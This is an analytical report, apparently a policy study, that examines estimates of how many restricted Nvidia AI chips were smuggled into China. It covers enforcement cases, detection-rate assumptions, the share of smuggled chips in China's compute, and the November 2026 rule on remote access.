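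### Why the penalty totals mislead

BIS reports that penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In their November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments cited this increase right after describing their record against chip smugglers, so a reader could easily conclude that smugglers had paid the penalties.

Chip smugglers had paid very little of the $324 million, as far as the published cases show. Administrative penalties made up $108 million, of which $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design software and hardware to restricted Chinese organisations. The other $216 million was criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution for all kinds of export crime. The convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 include cases about firearms for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela.

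BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq. Of that, $252 million came from Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Both offences could help China design or make its own chips, but neither involved shipping Nvidia GPUs.

Financial penalties are a poor measure of action against smugglers. Cadence and Applied Materials are large companies that can pay them, but a shell company such as Janford may have almost nothing left after paying its suppliers, and the main threat to the people who run one is prison.

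### Why 2026 brought bigger cases

The two departments had counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026. The six are probably the Supermicro, Gatekeeper, Janford, ALX, Georgia and EarthMade cases, whose defendants were 16 individuals and one company, Hao Global.

Prosecutors announced three of the six cases in 2025 and three in 2026, so the number of new American investigations did not rise. The headline value rose from roughly $200 million to almost $3 billion, but this can't establish a trend because a single case, Supermicro, accounts for most of the increase.

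All three cases announced in 2026 concern schemes that began in 2023 or 2024, and two of the schemes had ended before 2025. The delays in the 2025 cases were 12, 13 and 34 months. In the 2026 cases, they were at least 21 months for Supermicro and at least 33 for EarthMade, and 29 months passed between the Georgia order and the charges. One would expect this pattern if the simpler investigations finished before the harder ones.

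Better enforcement may have contributed, since more staff can work through old leads. But most of the new money and officers arrived too late to explain charges in March 2026. The inspector general found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer Gerut interviewed, expected that most investigations under way in May 2026 would not produce charges for several years.

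Evidence about whether smuggling itself has grown has to come from other sources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. Over the two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, because an importer in China has less to hide than an exporter in Malaysia. But customs offices can also classify the same goods differently, and a two-year total doesn't show whether the flow was rising.

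Malaysia's two airport seizures in 2026 don't show whether the trade was growing. If schemes continue to take about two years to become public, most of those that began in 2026 will not be known before 2028.

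## Estimating the total and the undetected share

Any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips has to include a guess at how many went undetected. In October 2023, one central forecast for 2025 was only a few thousand chips, even if smugglers tried to operate on a large scale. By April 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and a later estimate may be higher.

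### The estimates since 2023

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) forecast that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. They thought smugglers could move about 5,500 in 2025 (95% interval 150 to 200,000) if they tried to operate on a large scale and nobody took new countermeasures. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above that range.

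The forecast predicted smuggling methods more accurately than numbers. Grunewald and Aird described shell companies that buy small batches and real cloud companies that buy in bulk. They also listed Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand among the likely transit countries.

In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The median was about 140,000, with a 90% interval from about 17,000 to 770,000. In 2023, the two had given even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. The new median was 11 times that number.

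The next estimate comes from Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Zakaria added 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, which must be a mistake, because Zakaria discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026. The article therefore came out only weeks before Epoch AI's own estimate of 29 April 2026.

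ChinaTalk's total and its interval both need correcting. Zakaria counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, but about a third of them were slower A100s in the CNAS model. Epoch AI's conversion gives 103,000 H100e for 2024, which would bring the total down to 415,000. The published interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, comes from adding the two years' low ends together and their high ends together. That is too wide for a 90% interval unless the two years' errors are perfectly correlated.

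The newest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. That is probably too low once servers and cooling are included. 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 750,000 Blackwells at two kilowatts each, which is 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

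Both results are far above Epoch AI's median, and the second is above the top of its interval. But SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2026, so its figure may include most of a year that Epoch AI did not cover. SemiAnalysis also shares its detailed data only with paying subscribers, which makes the number hard to check.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | October 2023 | 2025, if smugglers aimed for large volumes | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
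| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 770,000 (90%) |
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million (stated as 90%) |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |
| SemiAnalysis | November 2026 | Probably to late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures share much of their content, so they support one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's seller counts in one of its two methods. If CNAS was wrong about the sellers, the mistake affects all three estimates.

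### From seller counts to a total

CNAS's main calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It starts from the roughly 70 distributors that reporters found in 2024 and uses a range of 38 to 150. It assumes each seller sells between 17 and 1,000 chips per month.

The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total. CNAS adds a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert between 40% and 99% of them. CNAS gave a 20% chance that this route operated alongside the first in 2024, so including it raises the median only modestly. The second route looks more important now than it did then, because Megaspeed is a cloud company.

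Sales per seller are the weak point of the estimate. CNAS calculated from news reports that the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the range it used. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell 15,000 chips. CNAS went higher because reporters had also found single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few traders of that size can sell more than all the others combined. The correction is sensible, but most of the 118,000 chips now come from an assumption about large sellers, and reporters had found very few of them.

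CNAS separately checked its main estimate by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips, close to the 100,000 that CNAS reports. The agreement with the main estimate is not strong evidence, because the stock figures seem high for sellers advertising on such sites. At the gray-market price of $50,000 per H100, the average server listing would represent $60 million of stock. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

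Epoch AI adapted the seller method for its resale estimate. It kept CNAS's range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also kept CNAS's sales volumes, except for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20. For those months, it allowed for sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year. The distributor Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months, a rate of roughly 38,000 chips a year by Epoch AI's conversion.

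Epoch AI also had to assume how much sales volume differs between sellers. If every seller sells the midpoint of 1,560 chips, the total for 2024 is the same 118,000. If each seller's volume varies independently across the range, a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 and the total to around 200,000 (assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Epoch AI chose a model between these extremes, in which sellers' volumes tend to rise and fall together from year to year but also differ individually. This assumption alone could change the median by more than half.

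Finally, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of chips pass through sellers (90% interval 57% to 96%) and divides by that share, which raises the total by about a fifth. The resale method's median estimate is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### From known cases to a total

The diversion method starts with chips that left legitimate trade. Epoch AI adds up the alleged cases on its list, about 282,000 H100e, and lowers this figure to account for chips that may not have reached China and reports that may be wrong. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that investigators and reporters have found. If they have found a quarter, for example, the total is four times the amount found.

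A simplified version shows how this works. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro (half to all delivered) and Megaspeed (none to all), and counting the rest of the list in full, gives:

- three quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e, or about 106,000
- half of Megaspeed's 111,000, or about 56,000
- all of the other 30,000

These add up to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median adjustment for inaccurate reports keeps 80% of that, or 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives a total of about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give about 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give about 190,000.

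The discounts here are illustrative. Epoch AI draws each input at random from its range many thousands of times and reports the spread of the answers, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified version is still close enough to show which assumptions matter:

| Assumption about the cases | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
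| As in the example | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| All of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 2.0 million | 790,000 | 250,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips did | 1.1 million | 430,000 | 140,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's, and only $510 million of Supermicro servers | 470,000 | 190,000 | 60,000 |

The assumptions about the two large cases change the result by a factor of about four, and the detection rate by a factor of eight. At an 80% detection rate, the example's total is lower than the total in Epoch AI's list of alleged chips, because the discounts remove more than the undetected schemes add.

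### Averaging the two methods

Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000. It is a little odd that this is closer to the resale result, since the diversion result is supposed to count for more.

Epoch AI explains that the combined median rises because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a typical draw from one with a very high draw from the other gives a high result. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two draws are rarely extreme in the same direction.

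The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Assuming they are, and giving the diversion method a weight of 60%, reproduces Epoch AI's published result almost exactly. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables. They total only about 9,200 H100e, but the large orders among them also helped set the range for how much a seller can supply. The $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include Supermicro servers from the indictment. Both methods also depend on the same few news investigations for evidence of how large the hidden part of the trade might be.

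Epoch AI's diversion method alone implies about a one-in-five chance that smugglers moved fewer than 300,000 H100e. The combined estimate makes such a low total much less likely, mainly because of the averaging, and Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more.

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on sellers or indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* examines a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. At the average price and chip mix in Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate, that gap would equal about 102,000 chips, or 181,000 H100e. If that is right, a smuggling total below 200,000 H100e would mean that almost all of it went through Malaysia, which conflicts with the alleged routes through Thailand, Indonesia and Hong Kong. But classification differences or servers without AI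 chips may explain some of the gap.

Another check is to estimate how much compute China's AI industry needs and subtract the known sources. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, puts the need at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, domestic chips and rented foreign chips add up to about 2.4 million, which leaves 400,000, close to Zakaria's figure for smuggling. However, the close match is little more than a coincidence, because Corvino's total depends on a guess that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 24%, the total falls to 2.3 million, which would leave no smuggled compute.

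### Two cases and a multiplier

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 89% of Epoch AI's case list, and the estimate for each is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Because these two cases dominate the total, individual errors can't cancel out and make it more reliable, as they do in an ordinary sampling estimate.

Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies every error in the list. With an accuracy discount of 80% and a detection rate of 25%, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the total. If the same batch of 10,000 H100e were listed under two names, the estimate would be 32,000 H100e too high. At a detection rate of 10%, it would be 80,000 too high.

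A newly discovered case can sharply raise the estimate even when no more chips have been smuggled. With the same 25% detection rate, the simplified calculation would have given about 270,000 H100e on the day before the Supermicro indictment and 610,000 a day later. The Supermicro news had a smaller effect on Zakaria's median for 2025 in ChinaTalk, which rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

When investigators uncover a large smuggling scheme, it is reasonable to raise the estimate of total smuggling somewhat, since the case shows that schemes of that size are possible. But the chips in that case also move from the undetected part of the total to the detected part. If the earlier estimate was right, the total should stay about the same while the detection rate rises. An estimator who keeps the detection rate fixed will raise the total with every new case and mistake better enforcement for more smuggling.

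EarthMade's alleged shipments, which came to light after April 2026, might amount to 8,500 H100e if the chips were H100s. They are better read as some of the chips Epoch AI had already assumed were missing from its list. Adding them to the list at a fixed 25% would instead raise the total by 27,000.

The same goes, on a much larger scale, for The Information's report that Huang Le helped move 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion. With Epoch AI's chip mix for Supermicro, that would be about 424,000 H100e. Adding it to the list at a 25% detection rate would raise the total by almost 1.4 million, which is hard to believe. If the report is true, it is better evidence that the detection rate is now well above 25% than that the total is so much larger. The number of chips exactly matches Epoch AI's ratio of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, so someone may have calculated it from the dollar value,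 and it may not be independent evidence.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, based partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes a better comparison than drug smuggling, because invoices and messages from one caught chip trader can reveal years of earlier sales.

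Comparing chip smuggling with fraud or tax evasion has problems. Fraud victims lose money and may complain, but the buyer and seller of smuggled chips both get what they wanted, as in the drug trade. Tax authorities can also audit a random sample of returns to learn how much their ordinary checks miss. There has been no public equivalent for AI chips.

In principle, an agency with the server makers' sales records could choose 500 servers at random from those sold to Southeast Asia and ask to see each one running. If 50 were missing without a good explanation, the agency could estimate directly that up to 10% had been diverted. CNAS has proposed a rule that would make such a sample easier to draw. Owners who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to report the chips' serial numbers and new location or owner.

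Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference changes the low estimates but not the high ones. In the worked example, a 60% rate gives 255,000 H100e, compared with 190,000 at 80%.

Using a single detection rate for 2024 and 2025 is also a simplification. Cases usually take about two years to become public, and by April 2026 investigators had had much less time to uncover the 2025 schemes. If the true rate was 35% for 2024 and 20% for 2025, applying 25% to both years would overstate the 2024 total and understate the 2025 total. Since Epoch AI attributes about three quarters of the compute to 2025, the combined estimate would probably be somewhat too low.

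A scheme that moves thousands of servers should be more likely to be discovered than a trader with six chips, because it needs warehouses, large payments and many workers. Investigators could therefore have found a small fraction of the schemes but a large fraction of the smuggled compute. An estimate of the total should use the fraction of compute detected, and evidence about how many tax evaders or fraudulent companies get caught is a poor guide to that fraction.

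### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia has argued that large-scale smuggling is impractical, so the number of smuggled chips must be small. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’*. When the AI company Anthropic wrote about smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics, Fortune reported.

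The weight of the hardware is a good reason to doubt that couriers carry much of China's supply, but not that freight companies do, because shipping costs little compared with the hardware's value. At about $45,000 per chip, the price in Megaspeed's November 2025 import records, a 72-chip rack is worth over $3 million. Even if air freight cost $10 per kilogram, moving a two-ton rack would cost about $20,000, less than 1% of its value.

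The total volume would not stand out either. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole period is 466,000 chips, enough for about 58,000 eight-chip servers. Spread over two years, that is about 80 servers a day. At roughly 130 kilograms each, a day's servers would weigh about ten tons, a small part of the daily cargo at any large Asian airport.

Nvidia's stronger argument is that data centers need service and support after the chips are delivered. In July 2025, it called data centers built from smuggled chips "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" for this reason, according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). Large clusters do break down often, and Nvidia's engineers know the hardware best. ChinaTalk accepts that this may make smuggled chips hard to use in large clusters, but considers it an open question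 how well other engineers can repair them.

But this argument is about how useful the chips are, so it isn't evidence that few of them arrived. If the chips fail more often, the working stock would shrink over time, and none of the estimates subtracts broken chips. A 10% loss would reduce Epoch AI's median to about 594,000 H100e, a small change compared with the uncertainty about detection.

Nvidia also questioned the reported methods. In December 2025, after a claim that smugglers had set up and then dismantled data centers to supply DeepSeek, Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom data centers" but would pursue any tip, according to Gizmodo. CNAS had described a similar scheme six months earlier, based on 2024 reporting by The Information. In that scheme, a broker helped a Chinese company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, rented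 data center space to house about 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia inspected, and shipped them to China some weeks later.

By October 2026 Nvidia's position had shifted. After a report that B300s were in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This may be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e, which is only about 3% of the world's AI compute. But that is also about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025, so a quantity that is minor for Nvidia's sales can still be enough to supply a major AI developer.

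### What the December 2026 indictment could change

Epoch AI made its estimate more than seven months before prosecutors alleged that Shuwei Shao had ordered Supermicro servers for Megaspeed. The new charges do not add chips to the list, but they could affect three of the estimate's inputs.

The most obvious assumption to revise is the share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China, which is probably higher than half given the U.S. Department of Justice's allegation. Raising it to three quarters would increase the worked example's estimate from about 610,000 to 700,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate.

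Double counting is also more likely now. If Supermicro servers totaling 20,000 H100e also appear in Megaspeed's gap, removing the duplicates would lower that 700,000 by about 48,000. The overlap may be much smaller, because servers ordered through Shao's front companies would not normally count among Megaspeed's imports.

The effect on the detection rate is harder to judge but could be larger. Reporters investigated Megaspeed through customs records, while prosecutors built the Supermicro case on messages and sales. If both investigations led to the same network, there may be fewer large schemes left to find than a 25% rate implies. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag and release some fish, and if many in a second catch have tags, the lake probably doesn't hold many more.

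The comparison is imperfect because the two investigations were not independent. Prosecutors read the news, reporters talk to officials, and BIS had been examining Megaspeed since 2024. Large networks are also the easiest for both investigations to find. But even a moderate change in the detection rate would outweigh the other two effects. If three quarters of Megaspeed's missing chips were counted and the detection rate were 40%, the total would be about 440,000 H100e. Stronger evidence against Megaspeed could therefore lower the estimate of total smuggling.

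## The share of smuggled chips in China's total compute

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 35% of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, with a low estimate of 19% and a high estimate of 57%. These percentages assume that China held another 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own chip makers. The evidence for that figure is much stronger than the evidence for the smuggled total.

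### Legal imports and Chinese chips

ChinaTalk has published the most detailed breakdown of this legal and domestic stock. It takes foreign sales mostly from Epoch AI's data and Chinese sales largely from company reports.

| Source | Chips | H100e | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s and AMD equivalents, before October 2022 | 201,000 | 63,000 | Weak: sold worldwide, so China's share is a guess |
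| A800s and H800s, until October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 | Good: made for China |
| H20s and AMD equivalents, mostly until April 2025 | 1.53 million | 245,000 | Good: made for China |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | 701,000 | Fair: both the count and the conversion are uncertain |
| Nine other Chinese designers | 1.2 million | 204,000 | Fair: some counts stop in mid-2025 |
| Total | 4.4 million | 1.37 million | |

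ChinaTalk's total is higher than Epoch AI's 1.2 million, probably because Epoch AI's chip ownership data cover Huawei but none of the smaller Chinese designers. Without those designers' chips, ChinaTalk's count is 1.16 million.

| Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute | Share with a base of 1.2 million | Share with a base of 1.37 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 290,000 H100e | 19% | 17% |
| Median, 660,000 H100e | 35% | 33% |
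| High, 1.6 million H100e | 57% | 54% |

The choice of base affects the smuggled share much less than the uncertainty about smuggling does. The choice of unit has a larger effect than the base because H100e doesn't account for memory. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models for users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that work, the base would rise to 2.6 million and the median smuggled share would fall to about 20%. The true share would be somewhat higher, since smuggled Blackwells also have faster memory than an H100.

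The smuggled share could instead be higher if Chinese chips fall short of their rated speed. If they deliver only three quarters of it, the median share rises from 33% to 37%.

Calling Huawei's processors "domestic" also overstates their Chinese origin, since most of their dies seem to have come from TSMC through Sophgo. Epoch AI's smuggled total excludes these dies. If they supplied 590,000 H100e, the lowest estimate in the Sophgo case, about two thirds of the compute in China would depend on breaches of American export rules.

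Official Chinese figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a later government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year, or 1.6 million H100e if that figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic. Subtracting legally imported and domestically made chips would leave between 240,000 and 410,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But owners of smuggled chips may not report them to the government, and the two official figures imply that China doubled its compute in six months.

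### The H200s and other changes in 2026

US approval of H200 sales has so far added little compute in mainland China. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by mid-August. Grunewald put the mainland total at about 40,000 in November.

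Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 H200s per company, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says the chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

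Nvidia's licensed H200 revenue of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October equals sales of about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. If 40,000 entered the mainland, about 56,000 could be waiting elsewhere. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) estimates that 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong. That estimate is hard to believe without further evidence, because at the same price the chips would have cost $15 billion, about six times the quarter's licensed revenue.

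Prices suggest that few H200s were reaching China. EconoTimes reports that a Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each for two H200 cards, over twice the manufacturer's price.

Adding 40,000 H200s to the base lowers the median smuggled share by less than one percentage point. Smuggling and Chinese production during 2026 affect the share much more, and both are harder to count. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect server trade in public statistics for 2026. They infer from the average price of machines from Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000, that much of this trade is in AI servers. At $400,000 for eight Blackwells, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100e.

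That would bring Epoch AI's median to about 1.2 million H100e. It would also fit the same firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, excluding models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). Because both numbers come from SemiAnalysis, their agreement is not independent support.

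If Chinese designers added 900,000 H100e in 2026, as much as they had sold in all earlier years, the smuggled share would be about 36%, almost the same as a year before. If they added half as much, the share would be 42%.

### Compared with American holdings

At the end of 2025, China had 1.86 million H100e, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. This was about 9% of the world total of roughly 20 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute, or about 14 million H100e. Google alone held around 5 million.

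Those five companies had less than eight times as much compute as China, but they would have had about twelve times as much without smuggling.

The gap between Chinese and American compute may be growing. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. American companies are buying new chips quickly, though King's count may also include fewer smuggled chips.

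### Compute rented abroad

These figures exclude chips in data centers abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Until November 2026, American law mostly controlled where a chip went and who owned it, and a Chinese engineer who logged in to a server in Malaysia moved no hardware across a border. Renting access this way was generally legal if neither the server's owner nor the owner's parent company was Chinese, subject to sanctions and some limits on use.

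According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, BIS could have restricted such rentals through conditions on export licences but had not done so in the past. Carnegie found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but may prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

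ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented compute is about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown in that estimate is a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million and thinks the true figure is probably near the low end, which comes from reported rentals. The high end is what Chinese companies could rent if they took the entire market. King calculated it by starting with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracting chips that nobody offers for rent or that American AI labs already use.

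Adding ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented chips to the stock inside China gives a total of about 2.9 million H100e. Rented chips make up 36% of this total and smuggled chips 23%. Grunewald estimates their combined share at "almost half", a little lower than the 59% here.

Some chips are hard to classify as either smuggled or rented. Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips count as smuggled if they are in Shanghai and as rented if Alibaba is using them in Malaysia. A third group belongs to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which may have received hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, according to industry estimates that Asia Times attributes to Reuters. BIS says sales to these subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, so they may have been illegal even though the chips never entered China. ChinaTalk's rental estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies built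 abroad, so adding this group to it would count some chips twice.

Large training runs mainly need fast links between the chips, which sit in the same building. The engineers can be thousands of kilometers away, and the Carnegie Endowment's account of Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that they often are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for such runs, because of the delay in sending data, but that delay doesn't affect the links between the chips.

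### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure equal to a chip's operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), 790 million units equal about 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s.

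Small rentals can continue, but a training run like the one for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which took an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, would be at least six times over the limit. An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the threshold counts data centers that work as one system together. The rule also applies when an owner later switches existing chips to Chinese customers.

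Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so courts may have to decide whether those rentals were "generally legal".

Exporters are responsible only for what they know, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to rent computing power through a company that hides the customer's identity. Smugglers exploited the same weakness with false end users. Renters may find it harder to exploit for long, because a data center operator deals with its customer every day, while a server maker may never hear from a buyer again after delivery.

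The rule's first effects were commercial. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Smugglers could end up with some of those chips, and the rule would then reduce rented compute but increase the stock of chips inside China.

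Chinese developers that lose rented chips may struggle to replace them even with plenty of money. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief at The Information, says Moonshot and DeepSeek have more money than compute to spend it on (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

### From a national stock to a training run

China can't put all of its 1.86 million H100 equivalents into one model. DeepSeek trained V3 in roughly 57 days on the equivalent of about 0.1% of that stock, and V4-Pro probably used only about 0.3%.

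ChinaTalk's demand-side study estimates that China needs far more chips to run models for users (about 431,000 H100e) than for training (about 128,000). The training figure is based on an estimated 298 million H100e-hours of training a year and assumes that each chip is available for about 2,336 of the year's 8,760 hours. The study divides most of this training among some 20 companies and state organisations. An equal split would give each about 6,400 H100e, though the largest companies surely have far more. These numbers depend on assumed rather than measured rates of chip use.

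Many chips are also poorly suited to training, including the H20 and, reportedly, Huawei's Ascends. Excluding these, along with AMD's chips and the other Chinese designs, leaves a legal stock of A100s, A800s and H800s equal to about 217,000 H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up about 75% of the compute best suited to training at Epoch AI's median estimate, and 57% even at its low estimate.

This is much higher than the CNAS (2025) estimates for 2024, which put smuggled chips at 10% of the training compute China acquired and 6% of the compute for running models. CNAS also counted Huawei's chips, and its estimates came before most of the Blackwell smuggling. Chinese companies train some models on domestic chips, so 75% probably overstates the share of actual training done on smuggled chips. But the overall share of 35% probably understates how much Chinese developers depend on smuggled chips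 for their most demanding work.

To train a large model, a developer also needs many compatible chips in one building or in closely linked buildings, with fast networking, enough power and engineers who can replace failed parts. Thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results during training, and one slow connection can leave the other chips idle. Twenty companies with 5,000 smuggled chips each can't easily combine them into a cluster of 100,000.

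Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e could be spread across many small buyers or concentrated among a few large ones. If 66 buyers had 10,000 H100e each, none could match a large American cluster, but if six had 110,000 each, every one of them could train a model on more than ten times the computing power that V4-Pro probably used. The gray market's orders of a few hundred chips are evidence for many small buyers, while the Supermicro case's 80,000 chips are evidence for a few large ones.

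A developer can also train a larger model on a small cluster by running the cluster for longer, so even reliably knowing the size of China's biggest cluster would not be enough to put a firm limit on the country's largest training run.

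## What the cases imply for checking compute pledges

Epoch AI estimates that China has smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, so anyone checking a Chinese compute pledge would start out with a poor idea of how much computing power China has. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what China pledges.

### Four kinds of pledge

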